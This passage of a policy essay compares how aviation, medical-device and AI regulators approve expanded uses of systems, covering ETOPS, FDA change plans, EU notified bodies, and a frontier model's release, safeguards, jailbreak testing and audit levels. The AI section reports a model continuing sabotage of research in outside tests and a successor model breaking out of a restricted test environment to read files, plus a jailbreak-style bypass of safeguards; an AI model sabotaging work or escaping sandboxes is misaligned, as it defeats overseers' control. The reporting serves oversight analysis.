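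In May 2025 the FAA also renewed Boeing's wider ODA for three years. A Senate Commerce Committee document lists improvements that Boeing must complete in that time, including self-audits and its safety management system. Political pressure is again pushing for faster approval. *FAA proposes to speed new commercial aircraft certifications* (Shepardson, 2026) describes a plan to bring US requirements closer to Europe's, and *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification* (Ryan, 2026) reports the transportation secretary's complaints about long approval times and foreign competition. Common standards would save manufacturers from proving the same thing twice, without necessarily weakening any check. But faster approval with the same number of FAA engineers would probably mean more delegation.

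### Earning the right to cross an ocean

For decades, US rules kept twin-engined airliners within 60 minutes' flying time of an adequate airport, measured at their speed on one engine. Airlines flying them across the Atlantic had to take indirect routes to stay near Iceland or Greenland, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Moments Milestones Old Faithful* describes. As engines became more reliable, airlines pressed for longer limits. The FAA allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988. These longer flights became known as ETOPS, now short for "extended operations".

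The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) describes two separate approvals, one for the combination of aircraft and engine and one for the airline. The aircraft-engine combination normally needed at least 250,000 engine-hours in service. To fly up to 120 minutes from an airport, it could have no more than about one in-flight engine shutdown per 20,000 engine-hours. For 180 minutes, the limit was one per 50,000. The aircraft also needed backup systems that would outlast a diversion to an airport, such as three independent generators and enough fire suppression for the cargo hold. The airline needed a year's experience with the aircraft before flying 120 minutes from an airport, and another year at 120 before moving to 180, though the FAA could accept less.

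The method worked because the FAA counted single-engine shutdowns, which are common enough to measure, rather than the loss of both engines, which it wanted to prevent. In 250,000 hours, an engine that just met the 0.02 limit would shut down about five times. If shutdowns happened at random, an engine with a true rate of 0.05 would have only about a 1.5% chance of five or fewer. Serious robotaxi crashes, by contrast, are too rare to measure in a short trial.

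FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003) gives the formula that connects shutdowns to the disaster. If the engines fail independently, the risk of losing both on a flight is proportional to

L × D × E²

where L is the length of the route, D is the average diversion distance and E is the shutdown rate. The rate is squared because two engines have to fail. On an eight-hour flight that was always 120 minutes from an airport, a rate of 0.05 gives a risk of about one in 12 million. At 180 minutes and a rate of 0.02, it is about one in 52 million. The FAA let airlines fly half as far again from an airport, but it demanded so much more reliability that the calculated risk fell by about three quarters. At a rate of 0.01, the FAA's working group concluded, independent engine failures no longer justified a limit on distance.

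The formula fails if one cause can stop both engines, such as a mechanic making the same mistake on each. ETOPS rules therefore restrict "dual maintenance", where the same mechanic works on both engines. They also require airlines to plan fuel for a bad diversion.

Approval was never final. The FAA tracks each combination's shutdown rate across the world fleet, and its *Appendix K* specifies a 12-month rolling average for new approvals. If the rate rises above the target, the FAA asks the makers what they are doing about it. It can then order repairs or withdraw the ETOPS approval. The FAA could use the data to decide when to act, and the possible loss of ocean routes gave makers and airlines a strong reason to fix problems early. The data would have achieved less if the FAA could only complain about a high rate, and without an agreed rate the FAA would have had to argue over every incident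 before using its powers.

Boeing wanted its 777 to have 180-minute approval on the day of its first delivery, before it had any service record. The FAA agreed and created a process called "early ETOPS". Boeing had to show that the new aircraft did not have the design flaws that had caused trouble on earlier ones, complete demanding ground and flight tests, and run a system for reporting and fixing faults that continued after the launch. European regulators were less convinced and held their airlines to 120 minutes for the first year. Their airlines could not fly some routes during that time, but the regulators did not rely on tests alone.

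ETOPS has a very good record. Flights rose from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to over 1,000 a day in 2004, while engine shutdown rates fell to less than half those of the 1980s. By 2007 there had been more than 5.5 million ETOPS flights, according to an article from Boeing's own magazine hosted by AeroSavvy (2015). Airways Magazine's *ETOPS History Evolution Applications* reports approvals of 240 minutes for the Airbus A330 in 2009 and 330 minutes for the 777 in 2011. Engines would have improved anyway, so ETOPS doesn't explain all of these gains, but the FAA greatly expanded its scope while maintaining the safety record that justified each step.

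The work also revealed a gap in the rules for other aircraft. Airliners with three or four engines could fly any distance from an airport without planning fuel for a loss of cabin pressure. Boeing counted 73 such losses at cruising height between 1980 and 2000, and 33 of them happened on these airliners. Their operators objected to new rules, saying that 35 years of experience showed no need for change. The FAA replied that more of the flights now crossed the poles and that the US military had abandoned diversion airports such as Adak and Wake Island. In 2007 the agency extended some ETOPS requirements to passenger flights by three- and four-engine aircraft more than 180 minutes from an airport.

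### Would this work for software that changes every month?

The number of hours is not the main obstacle, because a large fleet could build up a record between software releases. If each of the 3,871 driving systems in Waymo's recall ran for ten hours a day, together they would log 250,000 hours in about a week. Only hours in the new conditions should count, though, and a robotaxi that has just started driving on motorways at night would collect those more slowly.

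But a 12-month average would be slow to reveal that a new version was failing more often. If a company released software every month and the latest version tripled the failure rate, the average would rise by only about 17% in that month. A regulator would need to count each version's failures separately, and restart the count when a release altered something that the expansion depended on. Aviation's division of changes into minor and major could help, but the developer would usually propose the classification.

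Software failures are also less independent than engine failures. A broken part in one engine doesn't break the other, but every car in a fleet may run the same faulty program, as Waymo's did in the freeway construction zones. Squaring a failure rate would badly understate the risk from a shared fault, as would any safety argument that relies on two copies of the same software to check each other.

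A regulator would also have to find an equivalent of the engine shutdown, an event that is much more common than a disaster, hard to hide and clearly connected to the harm. Driving into a closed lane is a fair candidate for robotaxis. For an unsupervised language model, it might be an action the user had not authorised, but unauthorised actions are harder to detect, and nobody has a formula for estimating the risk of serious harm from their frequency.

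The 777's approval is therefore a better model for fast-changing systems than slowly accumulating hours of operation. The developer would test each important release for the failures found in earlier ones before using it in the wider scope, report faults afterwards, and agree in advance on a fault rate at which it would lose the new permission. If it lost that permission, it could return to the smaller scope while it fixed the problem, as an airline can return to routes near airports.

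## Medical devices: new uses, small changes and changes approved in advance

The FAA approved the Boeing 777 for long ocean flights before the aircraft had any service record. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can go further with AI software by approving a change before the maker has made it. Few makers have asked for such approval. For most other changes to moderate-risk devices, the maker decides whether the FDA needs to review them.

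### Three routes to the US market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most Class I devices, such as sticking plasters, need no review before sale. Class II devices, such as software that marks suspicious areas on a scan, usually need 510(k) clearance. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, are the riskiest and normally need premarket approval.

For 510(k) clearance, the maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate. Laboratory tests, or tests on stored images for software, are often enough, so many makers never run a clinical trial. The FDA may have cleared the predicate by comparing it with a still older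 device, and small differences can build up along the chain. Researchers have used recall rates to study how much this matters.

A novel device has no predicate. If its risk is low or moderate, the maker can file a De Novo request. The FDA judges the device on its own evidence and writes rules for devices of that type. It did this in 2018 for IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the photographs. Makers of similar software could then use IDx-DR as their predicate.

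Premarket approval is the most demanding route. The maker generally needs clinical evidence, and the FDA must refuse approval if the manufacturing process breaks its quality rules.

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices. The FDA cleared most of them through 510(k), so the 510(k) rules on later changes matter most for medical AI.

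### Who decides whether a change matters

A maker with 510(k) clearance for a device needs a new clearance if a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change in intended use. The maker judges whether a change meets that test. If it decides that the change doesn't, it records the change and its reasons in an internal document, which the industry calls a "letter to file", and starts selling the new version without submitting anything to the FDA. An inspector may read the document later, perhaps after several years, and disagree with the maker's decision.

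The maker of the software that detects eye disease in photographs can normally document a security fix without submitting a new 510(k). If retraining raises the share of cases the software catches from 90% to 95%, the maker should probably submit one, because even an improvement changes how the device performs clinically. Selling the software to pharmacies, where shop staff would take the photographs, would very likely require a new 510(k) too. If a retrained version has the same overall accuracy but does slightly better with one camera and slightly worse with another, a careful engineer could argue for or against a new submission, and not submitting would save the company a fee and several months.

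Unlike California's list for driverless cars, the FDA's test covers software, but it depends far more on the maker's judgement. The FDA does tell makers to compare each new version with the last one the agency cleared, not the last one they sold. Otherwise a maker could change a cleared device substantially through steps that each looked insignificant, a tactic the FAA also blocks.

Makers of devices with premarket approval have less freedom. They must report even changes they consider harmless, and most changes that affect safety or effectiveness need a supplement to the original approval.

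| Filing | Typical change | When the maker may start |
|---|---|---|
| Panel-track supplement | A new indication, or a significant change in design or performance, that needs substantial clinical data | After FDA approval |
| 180-day supplement | A significant change to components, materials, design, software or labelling | After FDA approval |
| Real-time supplement | A minor change that the maker and the FDA can review together in a meeting | After FDA approval |
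| Special supplement | A stronger warning or a better quality check that makes the device safer | Once the FDA confirms that it has received the filing |
| 30-day notice | A change in manufacturing method | After 30 days, unless the FDA objects |
| Periodic report | A change that does not affect safety or effectiveness | Immediately |

The panel-track supplement is the closest thing the FDA has to a special procedure for scope expansions. Makers use it mainly for new indications, and it requires clinical data on the new use. If the eye software had premarket approval for specialist clinics, its maker would probably have to test it on pharmacy customers, with pharmacy staff taking the pictures. California sets no minimum for robotaxi testing on the new roads, so the FDA's procedure is stronger on this point. But it also costs much more and applies to few AI devices, because few have premarket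 approval.

### What a change plan contains

Both systems assume that a device stays mostly the same once it is on sale, but makers of AI software can keep improving it with new data. The FDA proposed a solution in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. A maker can now include a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) when it applies to market a device. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the maker can later make the listed changes without a new submission. The plan may contain only changes that would otherwise have needed a new submission.

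The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. The first, the description of modifications, lists each change and what the device should be able to do afterwards. The FDA wants a short list of specific changes that the maker can test, so "improve the algorithm" would not be enough. The maker also has to state whether people or software will install the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA is willing to consider software that updates itself, and suggests that makers limit how far the software may change.

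In the modification protocol, the maker describes how it will collect data, retrain the model, test each change and release the update. The protocol also sets the pass mark for the tests. The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from different hospitals or clinics.

The third part, the impact assessment, sets out the benefits and risks of each change and how the tests address the risks. In a webinar on the guidance, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), officials said the maker should compare each changed version with the unchanged device and consider the combined effect of all the changes.

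Small losses can add up if a plan compares each retrained version only with the version before it. Suppose each version may catch two percentage points fewer cases than the last. After five updates, software that once caught 90% of cases could catch only 80% without failing a test. In the FDA's example of a hospital patient monitor, each version must instead perform within a fixed margin of the original device, however many times the maker retrains the software.

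### More phones, and a version for patients

Another of the FDA's imaginary devices analyses photographs of skin lesions to help a family doctor make a diagnosis. The maker has validated it with one camera. The maker's plan allows it to add smartphones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification, as long as the software reaches a set level of performance on them.

The maker picks two phones and checks their cameras against the specification. It runs the test in the protocol and finds that the software performs as well as before, within the plan's statistical limits. It updates the labelling, tells users that the phones are compatible, and files its records. Doctors can start using the phones without another FDA review of the change.

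The FDA leaves the numbers in its examples blank, but they determine how much such a test can show. Suppose the software originally caught 90% of melanomas and the plan allows a loss of at most five points. The maker photographs 100 melanomas with a new phone and the software catches 90. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 96%, so the maker has not ruled out a loss of more than five points. If the software catches 360 out of 400, the range narrows to about 87% to 93%, and the phone passes. The FDA can insist on the larger test when it reviews the plan, before anyone knows the result. A maker that chose its own test afterwards could keep looking for one that the phone passed.

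Next, the same maker wants to sell a version directly to patients that would analyse a photograph of a mole and advise them whether to see a dermatologist. The plan does not cover this, so the maker needs a new submission, even if the model is identical.

The law requires every change in a plan to keep the device within its intended use. The FDA also generally wants changes to stay within the indications for use, because it would find most new indications difficult to judge in advance. With a new phone, the main danger is a worse picture, which the maker can test for. When patients use the device at home, the dangers depend on what they do. They may photograph the wrong mole, use bad light, or ignore a growing lesion because of a reassuring answer. More alarms will also be false, as with the eye software in the pharmacy. Nobody can set a sensible pass mark for these problems before knowing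 how common and serious they are.

There are exceptions. A plan may allow the maker to add a compatible device to the indications, or to improve performance for a group of patients the indications already include, but only if the plan lists the change. In one example, software for ultrasound images of the shoulder is already indicated for children, and the maker retrains it to work better for some of them. The maker still needs a new submission before it can advertise the improvement, because the plan did not mention it.

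A maker may also need a new submission if it changes the test set out in its plan. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan allows the maker to retrain it for patients with a particular condition, but the maker checks the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. The FDA would require a new submission, even if the new standard were better. Otherwise, a maker could in effect set its own test by replacing the standard whenever the original proved inconvenient.

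The extra phones are also a scope expansion, since they let doctors use the software with equipment the FDA had not previously approved for it. Advance approval can therefore work for some expansions, as long as the regulator can name the main hazards and set a test for each. A robotaxi company might get advance approval for another district with the same kinds of streets, if its cars passed set tests there. Motorways at night would be a much worse candidate, because the main hazards are harder to list in advance. A plan written before Waymo opened freeways to the public might well have left out construction zones.

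### What the FDA gives up

Under a plan, the FDA judges the test in advance (regulator demonstration) and the maker later judges whether the device has passed (self-attestation). The FDA does not intend to check again whether changes made under the plan were adequate, even when the maker files a new submission for something else. The maker has much less discretion than with a letter to file, because it has to apply a pass mark that the FDA has already accepted, but it could still misreport the result. If the maker departs from the plan, it will generally be selling the device illegally. If the FDA finds out, it can have the devices seized or seek a court order.

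Much therefore depends on the maker's quality system, the internal procedures by which it controls and records changes. Under premarket approval, the FDA must refuse a plan if the maker's manufacturing breaks the quality rules. Under 510(k), it can generally withhold clearance for such a violation only if it is likely to create a serious risk to health. Most AI devices use 510(k), so the FDA may have to trust makers' internal procedures while having less power to require good ones.

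Monitoring after an update is another weak point. The law lets the FDA require makers to notify it if a device does not work as intended under its plan, and the guidance asks makers to consider when they would return to an earlier version. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review of the public record up to April 2026, found 34 radiology AI devices with plans. None of their public summaries described continuous monitoring or how large a decline in performance would trigger retraining. The full plans may contain such triggers, but a hospital choosing between two products can't check. The FAA's rules for twin-engined airliners state the rate of engine shutdowns at which it will step in, and a similar public threshold for missed cancers would be valuable.

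In November 2025, Congress used the FDA's funding law for fiscal year 2026 to give the agency 90 days to report on whether it needs new powers to monitor AI devices in use, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Few makers use the plans

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found such plans for 43 of 794 AI devices (5.4%) that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 72% of the 43 plans had all four elements that the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a plan for notifying users. The researchers worked from FDA databases, so the other plans may include elements that weren't made public.

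Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and suspect unidentified barriers. One reason is probably that the FDA did not finish its guidance until December 2024. Of the 34 radiology devices with plans, 22 were cleared in 2025. Another reason may be that a maker has to know what it will want to change, and how it will test the change, before it starts selling the device. Some makers may also use a letter to file instead, because a maker that can reasonably call a change insignificant doesn't need a plan for it.

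Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA aims to finish its wider guidance on managing AI devices by autumn 2027 and to draft advice on generative AI. Other countries may adopt change plans too, now that an international forum of device regulators has agreed on principles for such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

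Some companies would rather avoid the review. The FDA recently refused a petition to exempt computer-aided detection software from 510(k). The exemption would have left the software's makers to attest to their own products. The FDA has exempted other devices, and RAPS's *FDA to exempt five more unclassified devices from premarket notification* describes the latest exemptions.

### Outside reviewers: advice in America, certificates in Europe

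The FDA has let private organisations review some 510(k) submissions since 1996. Under the FDA's *510(k) Third Party Review Program* (2024), the maker of an eligible low- or moderate-risk device can send its submission to a reviewer that the FDA has accredited. The reviewer examines it, asks for anything missing and recommends a decision. The FDA then has 30 days to decide. The maker pays the reviewer and owes the FDA no fee.

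The FDA can suspend a reviewer or withdraw its recognition, and when it decides which types of device are eligible, it considers whether they are implants or keep patients alive. It also wants to stop routinely repeating the reviewers' work, which is sensible because a second full review would defeat the purpose of saving time. But the FDA's power to refuse a device will be less useful if it rarely checks closely enough to find reasons for refusal.

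During the Covid-19 pandemic, the FDA itself contracted with an outside organisation to review more than a hundred requests for emergency authorisation of diagnostic tests. Under the current guidance, makers generally send such requests to the FDA, which may pass them to a reviewer under contract, so the maker doesn't choose who examines its product. This removes much of the conflict of interest that worries critics of paid audits, and the ordinary 510(k) programme could adopt the same arrangement.

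The European Union gives private reviewers much more power. Makers of most Class I devices, the lowest-risk group, declare their own compliance with EU law. For riskier devices, the maker needs a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that a member state has designated and supervises. The maker chooses the body and pays its fees. The device doesn't normally need approval from a public authority too, though national authorities can later take a dangerous device off the market. A notified body certified the French company PIP, which filled breast implants with industrial silicone.

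EU law limits how much a maker can shop around for a notified body. A maker can't apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment, and must disclose any earlier application that another body refused. The body also audits the maker at least once a year and must sometimes arrive unannounced, but it still has a reason to keep the maker as a customer because the maker pays its fee.

Whether a change needs the notified body's approval depends largely on the device's class. For Class III devices and most Class IIb implants, the body examines each device's technical file, and the maker must then get its approval for any change that could affect the device's safety, performance or prescribed conditions of use. Using a heart valve in a new group of patients would clearly be such a change. The body decides whether a supplement to the certificate is enough or the device needs a new assessment.

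For Class IIa devices and other Class IIb devices, which include much diagnostic software, the body approves the maker's quality system and examines the files of a sample of devices. The maker has to tell the body about planned substantial changes to that system or to the range of devices it covers, and the body decides whether another audit is needed. A small software update may need no approval. Moving the eye software into pharmacies should count as a bigger change, but the maker decides that first, much as it would under 510(k).

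### Europe's proposed reform

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to simplify these rules. Trevino, in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, lists looser classification for some devices, more predictable timetables for notified bodies and an end to fixed five-year recertification. The reform was not yet law in early December 2026. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the European Parliament would vote on it that month.

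Looser classification could matter most for scope expansions, because a device that drops into Class I may no longer need a notified body for its first use or any later one. Ending the five-year cycle is easier to defend, because a fixed date makes notified bodies re-examine devices that have had no problems, and a device that starts failing in its second year shouldn't have to wait until its fifth. But notified bodies can't concentrate on the riskiest devices unless they know which ones are failing. RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reports that a trade group has asked for notified bodies to get access to Eudamed, the EU's device database, for this purpose.

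## AI models: model cards, developers' own rules and outside assessors

A general-purpose language model needs no licence in the United States and, unlike most diagnostic software, no certificate from a notified body before it is sold in the European Union. Its developer decides what the model is for, runs most of the tests and publishes the conclusions. Outside assessors gained much better access to the leading companies during 2026, but the companies still choose the assessors and agree the terms with them.

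### From a two-page card to a 300-page one

Buyers of early machine-learning systems often had no way to tell where a model would work badly. For example, commercial face-recognition systems were already in use when researchers found that they made more errors on darker-skinned women. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with each trained model, covering its intended use, its training and test data, and its results for different groups of people and under different conditions.

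A model card's intended-use section is the closest thing most AI models have to an approved scope. The developer lists the main intended uses and users, then the uses it considers out of scope. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a sample card for software that detects smiles in photographs. They listed harmless uses, such as adding cartoon smiles to pictures, and a mainly young audience, and they ruled out using the software to judge people's emotions. The card's test results supported the limit on age, because when the software labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups.

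A company that wanted to use the software on photographs of pensioners could see from the card a reason not to, but the card could not stop it. A developer may also define the intended use as broadly as it likes, just as Waymo obtained a permit for far more roads than it was ready to drive on. Mitchell and colleagues recognised that a card is only as reliable as its writers. They doubted that cards could soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading results, and suggested third-party audits as one complement.

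"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also called for a new card with every release. Its second example was software that scores how offensive a comment is. The software's first version did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better, so a card for one version would have misled users of the other.

Developers of large language models later expanded the idea into the system card, which covers the whole product, including its filters, tools and access rules. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in 2023. The wider scope matters because two products can contain the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organisations can use. Both have the same weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, but they have different safeguards, which a card about the weights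 alone would not describe.

That system card is more than 300 pages long. The extra detail gives critics more to examine, but they can't repeat most of the tests. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by a Norwegian research centre, assessed how transparent and verifiable the reporting was but did not test the models.

### Rules that developers write for themselves

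The leading developers have also written policies on when a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Each company sets its own thresholds. At Anthropic, staff run most of the tests and document their findings, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on what those findings mean for risk.

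The decision about biological weapons shows how much judgement this can involve. One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether a model could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. To test this safely, Anthropic gave teams 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. Three of the six biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three specialist teams, and outside graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

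Anthropic described this as its strongest single piece of evidence that the model might cross the threshold, but concluded that it did not, because the model was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious mistakes. Six teams are too few to settle the question, and the company admitted that the judgement was "much less clear" than for earlier models. Another careful company could have decided differently. Anthropic added new biology safeguards to the public version anyway, so the classification mattered less than it might have.

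A developer can also change which evidence counts. Anthropic used to rely on a set of automated research tasks to show that its models could not greatly speed up AI research. Mythos 5 passed the human thresholds on all but one task, so the company stopped using the set as evidence and now relies mainly on its staff's experience with the model and on trends in capability. Dropping tests that have become too easy is sensible, but outsiders will find the replacement evidence harder to check, especially since Anthropic keeps some of its measures of research speed secret for competitive reasons.

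### From Mythos to Fable

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of organisations that defend important software, because the model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It later extended access to several hundred organisations, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

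The expansion depended on Anthropic changing its safeguard, from limiting who could use the model in April to limiting what the public could do with it in June. A monitoring tool called a probe now monitors the model's internal activity on every request. If the probe detects signs of a possible cyberattack, a second AI system, called a classifier, helps determine whether to block the request. In Anthropic's apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests. Opus also answers most questions about biology and chemistry. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that Opus took over in fewer than 5% of sessions. Fable therefore had many more users than Mythos Preview but could be used for a narrower set of tasks.

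Whether that was safe depended on the classifiers. In one test, the safeguards flagged 407 of the model's 410 attempts to build attacks on the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A determined criminal would disguise the attack, so Anthropic also invited outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. A bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a brief test.

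If discoveries came at a constant rate, a thousand hours without one would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an average of one every 330 hours or so. A criminal group could easily spend that long searching. Anthropic expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. It wanted to make the search slow and difficult enough that it could catch the attacker first, and it began keeping business customers' traffic for 30 days to help with this.

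METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, checked a different claim, that the model could not automate AI research. It ran a pre-release version on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. With a little extra information from Anthropic, METR judged the model probably unable to "fully and reliably" automate research projects lasting several weeks. It added that a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information.

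To its credit, Anthropic printed these caveats in the card. In the summary at the front, though, it wrote only that METR's testing was "consistent with" Anthropic's own conclusion. That was true, but someone who read only the summary would think METR's evidence was stronger than it was.

The company also decides how serious an outsider's finding is. Outside testers gave Mythos 5 partly completed tasks whose earlier steps aimed to sabotage research, and it continued the sabotage more often than previous models did. Anthropic did not consider this actively dangerous, because the testers had written those earlier steps. When a partner later saw the successor model, Mythos 5.1, break out of a restricted test environment to read files, Anthropic rated the incident low severity. Both judgements may be right, but a company about to release a product should not make the final decision on them.

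### Three days on the market

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

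The concern turned out to come from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tried could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers no new capability. Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic reported, found both extremely strong. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, after what Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) called an 18-day standoff.

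Most of the technical case against the order comes from Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake. But even if the government's worry was justified, the order was a poor way to check whether a model was ready for wider use. Officials had helped to test the safeguards before launch, and they had no published standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before they act. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described their use of export controls as an escalation. The rule was about nationality, but it also cut off American users' access to the model.

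Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It has since promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is also drafting a scale for scoring jailbreaks. It would measure how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. An agreed score could let everyone know in advance when the regulator will step in, as the engine-shutdown rate does for airliners. But companies shouldn't set that score alone, since they would lose sales when the regulator acted on it.

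### What the law requires when a model changes

The EU's AI Act addresses scope most directly. Its heaviest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or decide who gets credit. If a developer makes a "substantial modification" to one, the system needs a new assessment. This means a change that the developer did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes planned and documented in advance are exempt. This exemption resembles the FDA's change plans, except that often no outside body has approved the developer's plan.

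In most cases the developer does the assessment itself, which the Act calls "internal control". A notified body must assess biometric systems, such as face recognition, unless the developer follows official European standards in full. The notified body that already checks a medical device also assesses the AI in it. A company that adapts a general chatbot to sort job applications takes on the full duties of a developer but can usually still assess its own work. These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. EU lawmakers have since postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

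The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act itself does not require developers to hire an outside evaluator.

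Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, and update it if the model's abilities or use change materially. Anthropic's expansion of access from selected organisations to the general public should count as such a change. Signatories must also have qualified outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or they searched early and found nobody suitable. The AI Office does not approve releases, though it can later investigate a model and order the company to restrict or withdraw it.

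California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must state the model's intended uses and any restrictions on its use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far they used outside evaluators, though they can comply by reporting that they used none. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar approach.

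| Rule | Change that triggers a new assessment or report | Must an outsider check before release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | Usually not; a notified body checks some biometric systems and regulated products |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | No single trigger; duties continue for as long as the model is on the market | No |
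| EU code of practice | A new model, or a material change in its abilities or use | Yes, with the two exceptions |
| California, SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | No |

California's robotaxi rules cover a move to a new type of road but not software changes. SB 53, also a California law, has the opposite gap, since it requires a new report when a developer substantially changes a model but apparently not when the developer opens an unchanged model to a much wider public. SB 53 also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but like the perjury rule for robotaxi companies, the ban doesn't cover honest mistakes.

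### Four levels of assurance

The law rarely requires an outside check or specifies how thorough one should be. "Independently tested" could mean three weeks of testing a chatbot or three years of testing inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell such checks apart.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
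| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through the developer's interface, plus a little internal information | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; anything the company hides |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of training and test records, internal safety documents, staff interviews | Careless safety work; selective reporting of good results; whether the tested model is the one on sale | Secret models or training runs; sophisticated fraud |
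| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment, including undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring tools or involves several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with inspections at short notice and checks on the computer hardware | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion |

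The biggest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. AAL-1 and AAL-2 auditors look mainly for mistakes and assume the company isn't deliberately deceiving them. AAL-3 auditors also look for fraud, and someone other than the audited company has to pay them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the top two levels not yet feasible. They recommended AAL-1 for frontier models in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

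METR's pre-release check of Mythos 5 was AAL-1 at most, because it used the developer's interface and a small amount of company information. An AAL-2 audit would have suited the expansion to Fable much better, because auditors could have repeated some of Anthropic's tests, examined the records of the biology exercise and confirmed that the public product contained the classifiers the testers had attacked.

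They would also have needed to keep checking the safeguards after launch. Anthropic changed one of Fable's safeguards within two days of the launch and added the new cyber classifier before bringing the model back on 1 July. A report on the safeguards as they stood on 9 June would have been out of date three weeks later, even though the model's weights had not changed.

### Assessors inside the companies

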